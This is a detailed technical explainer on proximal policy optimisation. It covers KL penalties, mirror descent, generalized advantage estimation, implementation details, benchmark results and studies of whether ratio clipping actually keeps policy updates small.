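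Theorists prefer KL(new, old) because the best new policy then has a simple formula. For a single state, let

$$q(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting $q$ into the penalised objective gives

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a) A(a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}, \text{old}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}, q).$$

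The first term on the right does not depend on the new policy, and the second is zero only when the new policy equals $q$. So $q$ is the unique solution, as *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) also states. With $\beta = 5$, an advantage of 1 multiplies an action's probability by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22, before renormalisation. An action with zero probability under the old policy keeps zero probability, however large its advantage.

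Penalising KL(old, new) gives the solution $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\beta/(\lambda - A(a))$. The constant $\lambda$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1, but finding it usually takes a numerical search.

A neural network cannot set the probabilities in every state independently, so it generally cannot reach $q$. By the same identity, maximising the penalised objective over the policies the network can represent selects the one with the smallest KL(new, $q$). Hsu and colleagues call this the information projection of $q$.

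### Mirror descent

The formula for $q$ links PPO-Penalty to mirror descent, an optimisation method. One step of ordinary gradient ascent maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a multiple of the squared distance from the current point. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) explains that mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a measure suited to the problem, called a Bregman divergence. The usual choice for probability distributions is KL(new, old). The updates then multiply probabilities instead of adding to them, so none can become negative.

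The expected advantage in a state is linear in the action probabilities, so it needs no approximation. An exact update with a KL(new, old) penalty is therefore one step of mirror descent in each state, with a step size of $1/\beta$. The order of the arguments matters here, though it hardly affects benchmark scores. *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the change from KL(old, new) to KL(new, old) as essential for its guarantees.

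The guarantees are much more favourable than the policy improvement bound behind TRPO, but they make strong assumptions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses problems with one decision each, such as a prompt and a complete response, and assumes that every update finds the exact maximum. After $t$ updates with step size $\eta$, the expected reward is within

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1/p_0)\right]}{\eta t}$$

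of the best possible, where $p_0$ is the initial policy's probability of giving an optimal response. If $p_0$ is 0.01 for every prompt and $\eta = 1$, the gap is at most 0.1 after 47 updates. If $p_0$ is one in a million, the same guarantee takes 139 updates. Because of the logarithm, a policy that rarely succeeds at first can still improve fairly quickly, provided that it succeeds sometimes.

Hsu and colleagues allow for inexact updates. Their bound concerns the average gap between the best action's advantage and the policy's expected advantage in a state, over $K$ updates. In terms of the penalty coefficient, it is

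$$\frac{\rho^2}{\beta} + \alpha\beta + \frac{\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{best}, \text{initial})}{K}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ measures how far each update falls short of the exact maximum. The first term favours a large coefficient, while the other two favour a small one because a strong penalty slows progress and gives optimisation errors more weight. The result requires that any mixture of two available policies is also available. A separate table of probabilities for each state meets this condition, but the Gaussian distributions common in robot control do not.

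These theorems do not cover PPO-Penalty as published, because it uses the KL divergence in the other direction and optimises only approximately. TRPO has a similar gap between theory and practice. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that researchers had justified TRPO through mirror descent without analysing what changes when a constraint replaces the penalty.

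### The natural gradient

For small steps, the two directions of the divergence agree. Both are approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix that also appears in TRPO. If $g$ is the surrogate's gradient, maximising $g^\top\Delta - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{\beta}F^{-1}g,$$

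which is a step of the natural policy gradient. An update of PPO-Penalty thus approximates a natural gradient step, but it gets there through many ordinary gradient steps and never has to solve a system involving $F$.

TRPO scales the same direction so that the approximate divergence equals its limit $\delta$, which amounts to setting $\beta = \sqrt{g^\top F^{-1} g / (2\delta)}$ for each batch. PPO-Penalty instead searches for a suitable $\beta$ by trial and error from one batch to the next.

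### Distributed PPO

The best-known early use of the penalty came from DeepMind in the same month as the PPO paper. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies to cross obstacle courses with a method they called Distributed PPO. Many workers run copies of the policy in parallel. Their pseudocode has the following steps for each round:

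1. Each worker runs the current policy, collects a batch and estimates advantages with the value model.
2. Each worker computes the gradient of the penalised objective on its own batch and sends it to a central process.
3. The central process waits for gradients from enough workers, averages them and updates the shared policy. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a set number of times.
4. The workers train the value model in the same way.
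5. Each worker compares its measured KL(old, new) with the target and raises or lowers the shared penalty coefficient by a small factor.

Heess and colleagues added two safeguards against overshooting within an update. When the divergence exceeds twice the target, they subtract a further $\xi\,(\mathrm{KL} - 2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}})^2$ from the objective, where $\xi$ is a fixed coefficient. This second penalty grows quickly and takes effect within the current update. When the divergence exceeds four times the target, the worker abandons the update and moves on to the next round. Taken literally, the pseudocode then also skips the adjustment of the main coefficient when it is most needed, but this is probably loose notation. Schulman's public code from 2016 already contained an extra penalty for large violations, so the simple rule in the PPO paper was not quite what its inventors ran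 in practice.

*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) tested early stopping with the clipped objective and found that it slowed learning considerably. It even raised the average divergence, which the study attributes to the clipped objective having too few passes over the data to take effect.

Heess and colleagues compared Distributed PPO with TRPO on three tasks: a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a humanoid with 21 powered joints, and an arm that had to reach a target from memory. The two algorithms performed similarly on all three, and adding workers reduced training time. Heess and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was loose, because the algorithms came from different code bases. They also tuned Distributed PPO's learning rates only coarsely and gave TRPO 100,000 samples per update, probably more than it needed. The results are good evidence that a penalty with ordinary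 gradients can match TRPO's performance on such tasks, but weak evidence about relative speed.

On the obstacle courses, the walker was rewarded mainly for moving forward and learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The humanoid's results varied a lot between runs with identical settings. *Realizing Learned Quadruped Locomotion Behaviors through Kinematic Motion Primitives* (2018) later used the adaptive penalty to train a four-legged walking robot.

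### Adapting the learning rate instead

The same feedback can control the learning rate. If an update moves the policy too far, the algorithm takes smaller gradient steps on the next one. Schulman and colleagues did this in 2017 for an ordinary policy gradient method that they compared with PPO. They also did it for PPO when they trained a simulated humanoid robot in Roboschool to run, steer and get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

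Robot researchers now often combine this feedback with clipping. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot in a simulator that ran thousands of copies on one graphics processor. It learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Their version of PPO clips at 0.2 and adjusts the learning rate as follows:

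- if the KL divergence is more than twice the target, divide the learning rate by 1.5, but not below 0.00001;
- if it is less than half the target, multiply the learning rate by 1.5, but not above 0.01.

They credit the idea to Heess and colleagues, who had adapted the penalty coefficient rather than the learning rate. The learning-rate rule is safer than the original because a single adjustment is too small to jump over the acceptable range of divergence. The divergence of a small update grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, so one adjustment changes it by a factor of about 2.25, while the acceptable range spans a factor of four.

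A learning rate scales every gradient step, including the first, where the penalty has no effect. But unlike the penalty, it can't pull the policy back after an overshoot. It can also affect more than the policy. In RSL-RL, an open-source library that grew out of Rudin and colleagues' work, one optimiser trains both the policy and the value model, so a large policy change slows the learning of both.

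RSL-RL uses the adaptive learning rate by default. Its *Configuration* page lists a target KL divergence of 0.01 and a clip range of 0.2 as the standard settings. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) report in *RSL-RL* that several widely used robot simulation frameworks, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, include the library. Another library, skrl, offers the same kind of scheduler for PPO. Its default target is 0.008, with the same factors of 2 and 1.5, according to skrl's *KL Adaptive* page.

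Some projects have kept the rule with small changes. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) uses a target of 0.01 for a four-legged robot and measures KL(old, new), whereas Rudin and colleagues' pseudocode uses KL(new, old). *P3* (2026) uses a target of 0.02 and reports that without the adaptation, some algorithms collapsed abruptly late in training. This report appears in an appendix on training settings without a measured comparison, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

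The original penalty is still available in RLlib, a general-purpose library. Ray's *Algorithms* page describes RLlib's PPO as using a clipped objective and lists an optional KL term with an initial coefficient and a target divergence, so a user can run both of the 2017 mechanisms in the same update.

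## What else does a working PPO implementation contain?

Clipping and the KL penalty each take only a few lines of code. The rest of a PPO implementation collects data, estimates advantages and trains the value model. Most implementations also include several adjustments that the 2017 paper mentions only briefly or not at all.

### One iteration

An iteration of PPO, as Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017, has four stages:

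1. The current policy acts in $N$ parallel copies of the environment for $T$ time steps each.
2. The algorithm estimates an advantage for each of the $NT$ sampled actions.
3. It splits the samples into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each, usually with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts every parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. A pass over the whole batch is an epoch, and the algorithm makes $K$ of them.
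4. The updated policy becomes the old policy, and the algorithm collects a new batch.

For the simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each batch came from one copy of the environment run for 2,048 steps. Ten epochs with minibatches of 64 give the 320 gradient steps per batch mentioned earlier, or about 156,000 in a run of a million time steps. The Atari settings reuse each batch far less. The table also includes a configuration from *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026), which applies PPO to math problems.

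| Setting | MuJoCo, 2017 | Atari, 2017 | *The Two-Hump Problem*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel environments | 1 | 8 | 2,380 |
| Steps in each | 2,048 | 128 | 96 |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 1,024 | 228,480 |
| Minibatch size | 64 | 256 | 28,560 |
| Epochs | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 320 | 12 | 24 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 | 0.2 |

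The $T$ steps from one environment often begin or end in the middle of an episode. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a guide by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, explains that PPO can therefore learn from games lasting 100,000 steps without storing whole episodes. Collecting complete episodes instead is a common mistake in home-made implementations.

### Generalized advantage estimation

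When a segment stops before the episode does, the later rewards are unknown, and the value model's prediction has to stand in for them. The simplest advantage estimate relies on such a prediction after a single step:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This is positive when the reward and the next state together turned out better than the value model had predicted. PPO combines these one-step surprises by a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

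$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t-1}\delta_{T-1}.$$

(The PPO paper misprints the last exponent as $T-t+1$.) An implementation works backwards from the end of the segment, using $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$.

Suppose an episode lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end. The value model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three states, and $\gamma = 0.99$.

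| Step | V | Reward | A with λ = 0 (equal to δ) | A with λ = 0.95 | A with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.433 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.204 | 0.360 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The second action led to a state that the value model rated lower, so with $\lambda = 0$ it gets a negative advantage. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it gets most of the credit for the reward that followed. The better estimate depends on whether the value model rated the third state correctly. If it did, the final reward came from luck or the third action, and the second action deserves no credit for it.

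With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for a complete episode is the discounted reward that followed, minus $V(s_t)$. An inaccurate value model does not bias the resulting policy gradient, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on chance at every later step. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is much less noisy, but any error in the value model biases the gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because more data reduces noise but not bias. Values between 0 and 1 are a compromise. At the usual 0.95, a surprise 50 steps later has a weight of about 5%, compared with 61% from discounting alone.

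A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 also reduces noise, but if the real goal is undiscounted reward, it causes bias even when the value model is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only when the value model is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues suggest that this is why the best $\lambda$ in their experiments was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

### The value loss and the entropy bonus

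The value model learns from the same minibatches as the policy. Its target for each state is the advantage estimate plus its own earlier prediction, so in the example the first state's target is $0.5 + 0.433 = 0.933$. The complete objective is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1\big(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2 + c_2 H(s_t)\right],$$

where $L_t^{\text{CLIP}}$ is one sample's contribution to the clipped objective and $H(s_t)$ is the entropy of the policy in that state, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\log\pi(a \mid s_t)$. Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. It is 0.69 for two equally likely actions and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Rewarding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. Schulman and colleagues set $c_2$ to 0.01 for Atari and left the bonus out on the MuJoCo tasks.

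The coefficient $c_1$ matters when the policy and the value model share a network, as they did for Atari, because their training objectives then compete for the same parameters. On simple control tasks, Huang and colleagues got clearly better results with separate networks.

### Additions found mainly in the code

Huang and colleagues compiled their 37 details by working through OpenAI's public code and reproducing its results. The code itself had changed over time. PPO scored about 275 at the Atari game Breakout in the 2017 paper, 114 with a 2018 revision and 409 with the final version. Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of PPO's lead over TRPO in reward to additions of this kind. The main ones are:

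- Value clipping limits how far the value model's prediction can profitably move on one batch. The loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the same prediction clipped to within $\epsilon$ of the old one. Unlike a probability ratio, a value has units, so the same $\epsilon$ is strict for large rewards and loose for small ones.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. It does not subtract the mean, which could turn a small reward for staying upright into a penalty. For Atari, the code instead replaces every reward by its sign.
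- Observation normalisation subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation. The code then limits the result, usually to between −10 and 10.
- Advantage normalisation subtracts the mean advantage of each minibatch and divides by the standard deviation. This can change signs. If every action in a minibatch did better than expected, the weakest ones end up with negative advantages, and the update makes them less likely.
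- Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length, across all parameters, exceeds 0.5. It has no connection with the clipping of probability ratios.
- Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate in a straight line to zero over the run, from 0.0003 on MuJoCo and 0.00025 on Atari.
- Small initial weights in the policy's last layer, about a hundredth of the usual size, make the first actions nearly independent of the state.

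These defaults have lasted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025), for example, takes its PPO settings for MuJoCo from Huang and colleagues.

Some implementations also use early stopping. They estimate the KL divergence between the old and new policies during the update and skip the remaining gradient steps once it exceeds a threshold such as 0.01. Schulman's earlier code and OpenAI's teaching code both do this, but OpenAI's main PPO code does not. Huang and colleagues include it as an option that is off by default. Their version stops training both the policy and the value model, while OpenAI's teaching code stops training only the policy. Neither version undoes the step that crossed the threshold.

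Implementations normally estimate the KL divergence from the sampled actions alone. The obvious formula averages $-\log r_t$, but Huang and colleagues recommend averaging $(r_t - 1) - \log r_t$ instead. If two equally likely actions move to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first formula gives −0.182 and 0.223 for the two actions, and the second gives 0.018 and 0.023. Both average to the true divergence of 0.0204. But with the first formula, a small sample containing mostly the first action would give a negative estimate. A true divergence can't be negative, and a negative estimate would never trigger a stop.

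The same measurements help find bugs. Every ratio should equal 1 on the first minibatch. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the estimated divergence generally stayed below 0.02, and a much higher value usually meant a mistake in the code.

### The original comparisons

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO-Clip with five other methods on the seven MuJoCo tasks, training each for a million time steps. They included TRPO, a plain policy gradient method with an adaptive step size, and the cross-entropy method, which tries many sets of policy parameters and moves toward those that score best. They also included advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy gradient method with a value model, both with and without a trust region. PPO did better than the others on almost all the tasks. The other methods were tuned implementations, but Schulman and colleagues had also chosen PPO's clip range on these same tasks,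 which probably makes PPO look slightly better than it is.

The Atari experiments compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 games, with three runs of ten million time steps per game. ACER is an actor-critic method that stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. The table shows the number of games in which each method had the highest average score.

| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
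| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO learned faster in most games, but ACER more often finished ahead. These win counts don't show the margins, some of which were very large in both directions. PPO's final score at Kangaroo was 9,929 against ACER's 50, while ACER's at Gopher was 37,803 against PPO's 2,933. Schulman and colleagues concluded that PPO performed similarly to ACER while being much simpler, which is fair considering both learning speed and final score.

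### A study of 250,000 agents

The 2017 comparisons tested complete programs, so they could not show which parts of PPO mattered. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They divided the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, sampling its settings at random and keeping everything else at a base configuration close to OpenAI's defaults. Their main measure was the 95th percentile of the scores obtained with a given choice, which is roughly the best score one could expect from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

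One group compared six policy objectives:

- the plain policy gradient;
- V-trace, which weights the policy gradient by a capped probability ratio;
- PPO-Clip;
- advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which makes sampled actions more likely with weights that grow exponentially with their advantages;
- V-MPO, which does much the same with only the better half of the samples;
- a limiting case of the last two, which gives equal weight to every action with a positive advantage.

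PPO-Clip was best on four of the five tasks and among the best on the fifth. With each objective at its own best settings, PPO-Clip was still best on the two hardest tasks, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst on every task, probably because neither works well with several passes over the same data. The base configuration came from PPO's code and may have favoured PPO, but nobody had tuned it for the ant or the humanoid, which were not among the tasks in the 2017 paper. Andrychowicz and colleagues decline to call any objective better in general, because some of the others were designed for different conditions.

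Their results for the additions were mixed:

| Choice | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | crucial on every task except the one-legged hopper |
| Advantage normalisation | little |
| Value clipping | harmful at every threshold |
| Gradient clipping | small gain |
| Learning-rate annealing | very small gains on most tasks, 15% on the ant |
| Smaller weights in the policy's last layer | large; 66% gain on the humanoid |
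| Separate policy and value networks | better on four of five tasks |
| Recomputing advantages before each epoch | best of four ways of preparing minibatches |

Andrychowicz et al. recommend starting with a clipping threshold of $\epsilon = 0.25$, $\lambda = 0.9$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.0003, and tuning the discount factor for each task. They clip the ratio to between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, where the original lower bound is $1-\epsilon$, so a threshold of 0.25 allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25.

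Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test PPO-Penalty on its own. They tried KL penalties and constraints in both directions, but always on top of the clipped objective. These helped only on the half cheetah, where the constraint's threshold made little difference. They suspect that clipping already keeps the policy close enough to make a KL term redundant. These experiments do not show whether a KL penalty could replace clipping. The comparison of objectives does not show this either, because they removed the KL constraint that V-MPO normally includes.

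### Later revisions to the advice

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, examined normalisation in 4.3 million PPO runs on five similar robot tasks. They tried 625 combinations of four settings and measured how much performance PPO loses when one combination is used for all five tasks. Advantage normalisation raised the best achievable performance but also made PPO depend more on tuning the settings for each task. Observation normalisation had no clear benefit.

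Both results differ from those of 2020. The entropy bonus may explain the difference for advantage normalisation. Adkins and colleagues used a bonus in every run, whereas the 2020 base configuration had none, and the bonus's strength relative to the rest of the objective depends on the scale of the advantages. Neither study therefore supports a rule for all tasks, and the case for observation normalisation is weaker than the 2020 advice to always use it suggests.

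The advice on parallel environments has changed more. In the 2020 study, performance fell sharply on some tasks as the number of environments grew, but Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, so more environments meant shorter segments. With 256 environments and a batch of 2,048, each segment is only eight steps long. Huang and colleagues objected that training time is what matters, and that many fast environments allow a longer run. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that, on ten Atari games, more environments tend to work better than longer segments for a fixed amount of data.

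In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) let the batch grow with the number of environments and treat each PPO iteration as one large step of noisy gradient ascent. If the policy moves too far on too little data, it bounces around a good solution without reaching it, and performance levels off. They tested this on a simulated locomotion task with 512 different robot bodies. Tightening the limit on policy change made an agent that had stopped improving start learning again at once, and loosening it made a better agent fall back to the lower level. Tuning the learning rate could not make up for a limit that was too loose.

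Running more environments in parallel helps by giving each update more data, which reduces the noise. It also lowers the effective step size, because the algorithm collects more experience before it replaces the old policy. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed as environments are added, and taking more gradient steps per batch. An earlier project on a set of difficult robot tasks had used minibatches of 98,304 samples with 24,576 environments. Returning to the default minibatch size of 16,384 alone improved PPO considerably.

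The largest experiment by Beukman and colleagues used Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. The standard configuration stopped improving before ten billion time steps and then got worse. With over a million environments on 128 graphics processors, PPO kept improving up to a trillion time steps. To save time, this run departed from their recipe by using minibatches 16 times larger and a learning rate four times higher. The analysis covers only tasks with frequent rewards. The older settings may still be better for short runs, since they found that the best amount of data per unit of policy change grows with the length of training.

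## Is clipping what keeps the new policy close to the old one?

Probability ratios regularly leave the clip range, but the average KL divergence between the old and new policies stays small in well-tuned runs. PPO can often do nearly as well without clipping if it uses a much lower learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues note a widespread belief that clipping is what made PPO better than TRPO. Testing that belief requires considering the ratios, the divergence, and performance without clipping separately.

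### Ratios outside the clip range

Wang and colleagues ran PPO on six MuJoCo tasks with $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, and recorded the ratios at the end of each update. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks. On the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker and a reaching arm, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result on the four-legged ant. PPO did best with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, but its ratios still ranged from 0.007 to 4.48, even though the clip range was 0.9 to 1.1.

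Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the rest of the batch pushes the ratio of a sample that the mask has dropped further out. Let $g$ be the gradient of the whole clipped objective. A sufficiently small step along $g$ has this effect if

$$\langle g, \nabla_\theta r_t \rangle\, A_t > 0.$$

The inner product is the rate at which $r_t$ changes along the step, so a positive product means that a good action's ratio is still rising or a bad action's is still falling. Over a million samples, the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. Unrelated gradients would satisfy it about half the time, which suggests that the rest of the batch moves a dropped sample's ratio back toward the clipping range somewhat more often than away from it. Momentum adds to the problem because the optimiser keeps following earlier gradients for a while after they have vanished.

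Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, describe a situation that makes the condition much more likely. The last hidden layer of a policy network turns each state into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer uses them to compute the action probabilities. During long training runs, many neurons in the last hidden layer can stop responding to their input. If only one still responds, the features of different states differ in only one number, and a gradient step for one state changes the policy in all of them.

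Suppose two states have feature values of 1 and 3, and the same action is good in both and starts with a probability of 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the second state reaches the limit first, at a probability of 0.6, and its sample stops contributing to the gradient. The first state's sample keeps raising the action's probability in both states until it reaches 0.6 in the first. By then the probability in the second state is 0.77, a ratio of 1.54.

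In their Atari experiments, Moalla and colleagues found that the ratios went furthest below the clip range when the features had nearly collapsed in this way. With richer features, they found no significant relation between feature quality and the size of the violations. Collapse therefore helps explain the most extreme ratios, but probably not the ordinary ones.

Many ratios can fall outside the clipping range even when the policy has changed only modestly. Robot policies usually draw their actions from a normal distribution. If an update shifts its mean by a fifth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.02, about the same as in the two-action example where both ratios were exactly at the edge of the range. Yet about 31% of the sampled actions then have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2, and the largest ratio among 2,048 samples is typically around 2. Wang and colleagues' 30% is therefore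 compatible with a modest update. Their ratios above 4 are harder to explain this way, and suggest that the policy moved much further in some states than in others.

Engstrom and colleagues found that TRPO's ratios also went outside PPO's range, even though TRPO limits the divergence explicitly. A ratio outside the range is therefore poor evidence that an update was too large.

### Does the KL divergence stay small?

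Even a ratio that stays in range guarantees little about the divergence, because it concerns only the action that the old policy happened to sample. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, KL(old, new) in a state can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio is within the limits. Suppose the old policy sampled the first of these three actions:

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
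|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sampled) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4999 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The sampled action's ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on this sample. KL(old, new) is about 1.37, nearly 70 times the value at the edge of the range in the two-action example, and it grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also objects that PPO-Clip does not constrain the probabilities of unsampled actions.

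The same thing can happen with continuous actions. Suppose the old policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it samples the action 0. A new policy with mean 0.21 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that action nearly the same probability density, so its ratio is about 1.1. But KL(old, new) is about 49, because the new policy assigns very low probability density to most of the actions that the old one took.

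Two points limit the significance of this theorem. Sun and colleagues point out that TRPO's improvement bound depends on total variation, which in the three-action example is 0.2, large for one update but finite. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the theorem considers a single sample, whereas PPO trains on large batches. Other samples from the same state, or from similar ones, would include the second and third actions and show that their ratios had changed.

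The average of $|r_t - 1|$ over fresh actions from the old policy is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. If nearly all the ratios in a large batch of such actions are close to 1, the policy can't have moved far on average. But PPO measures its ratios on the actions it has just trained on, and a network could fit those actions closely while changing differently elsewhere.

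Engstrom and colleagues also measured ratios and divergences on data held out from training, and saw little difference from the training data. On the simulated humanoid, the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the 0.07 limit of their tuned TRPO, with or without the additions from PPO's code. The divergence rose as training went on without the additions, but peaked halfway through and then fell with them, even though the clipped objective was the same.

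Wang and colleagues found that the largest divergence in any state grew during training. The average divergence can still be small if a few states account for most of the change. However, the runs that produced a small average used carefully chosen learning rates, so they don't show that clipping kept the average small.

### Training without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing five algorithms on three MuJoCo tasks. They tuned each algorithm and trained at least 80 agents for each score. In the table, "additions" are changes found mainly in PPO's code, such as reward scaling and learning-rate annealing.

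| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On the humanoid, PPO scored 806 with clipping and 831 without it, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so removing clipping made no clear difference. Removing the additions lowered PPO's score by 132 points, and adding them to TRPO raised its score by 444, enough to overtake PPO. In a separate test of every combination of four additions, on the humanoid and the walker, the best scores required reward scaling, learning-rate annealing and the initial weights.

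Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance and that the unclipped version "often matches" standard PPO. Their humanoid results support this better than their walker and hopper results. On the walker, PPO scored 13% lower without clipping, and the confidence intervals are far apart. On the hopper, it scored 6% lower, and the intervals overlap slightly.

The unclipped version also had its own settings. The search could choose which additions it used, whereas standard PPO had to take them as OpenAI's code defined them. More importantly, the search settled on much lower learning rates for the policy:

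| Task | Learning rate with clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

The unclipped policy was trained with a learning rate 5 to 7.5 times smaller than the clipped policy's. Other settings changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but smaller steps are the most obvious substitute for clipping. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might also have improved standard PPO, because PPO with a very large $\epsilon$ is the same as PPO without clipping.

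However, PPO did worse in experiments that removed clipping and left the other settings alone. Wang and colleagues, who call clipping indispensable, tested this on their six MuJoCo tasks and also tried loosening the clip range to $\epsilon = 0.6$. Both versions failed on every task. Their rewards fluctuated dramatically, and their ratios and divergences were much larger than those of standard PPO. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a milder effect in image generators. With the same configuration, PPO without clipping improved at first, then became less stable and ended with lower rewards on all three tasks.

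These findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. A learning rate that works for PPO with clipping is too high without clipping, and lowering it recovers most of the lost performance.

The large study by Andrychowicz and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because the plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst even though the study also varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They took this as evidence that some limit on policy change is crucial for learning from little data. But neither method is simply PPO without clipping. The plain policy gradient does not weight samples by the probability ratio, so it has no correction for old data after the first step, and V-trace caps the ratio differently. The study therefore shows that reusing data needs some safeguard, but not that the safeguard has to be clipping.

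### Learning rate and number of epochs

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that how far PPO moves the policy depends heavily on the optimiser. Adam, for example, normally changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At a rate of 0.0003, the usual 320 steps per batch can therefore move a parameter by at most roughly 0.1. A tenfold lower rate reduces that limit to roughly 0.01, whatever the objective.

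Sun and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. With a fixed learning rate of 0.0003, clipping alone did not keep the probability ratios within bounds on the ant task, and PPO soon stopped improving on both the ant and humanoid tasks at every clip range they tried. Lowering the learning rate over the run helped. But when they increased the number of epochs on each batch, with the same clip range and learning-rate schedule, the ratios kept growing.

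More epochs can also do lasting damage. Even with clipping, Moalla and colleagues saw performance collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four MuJoCo tasks. The collapse came sooner with more epochs, but it happened with every number of epochs they tried if training went on long enough. By then the network had also lost much of its ability to learn new outputs, so further training could not restore performance.

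However, cutting PPO down to a single epoch is unattractive because Andrychowicz and colleagues found that several passes over the data were crucial for learning quickly from limited experience. They also found that the learning rate very strongly affected performance, while clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 both worked reasonably well on every task.

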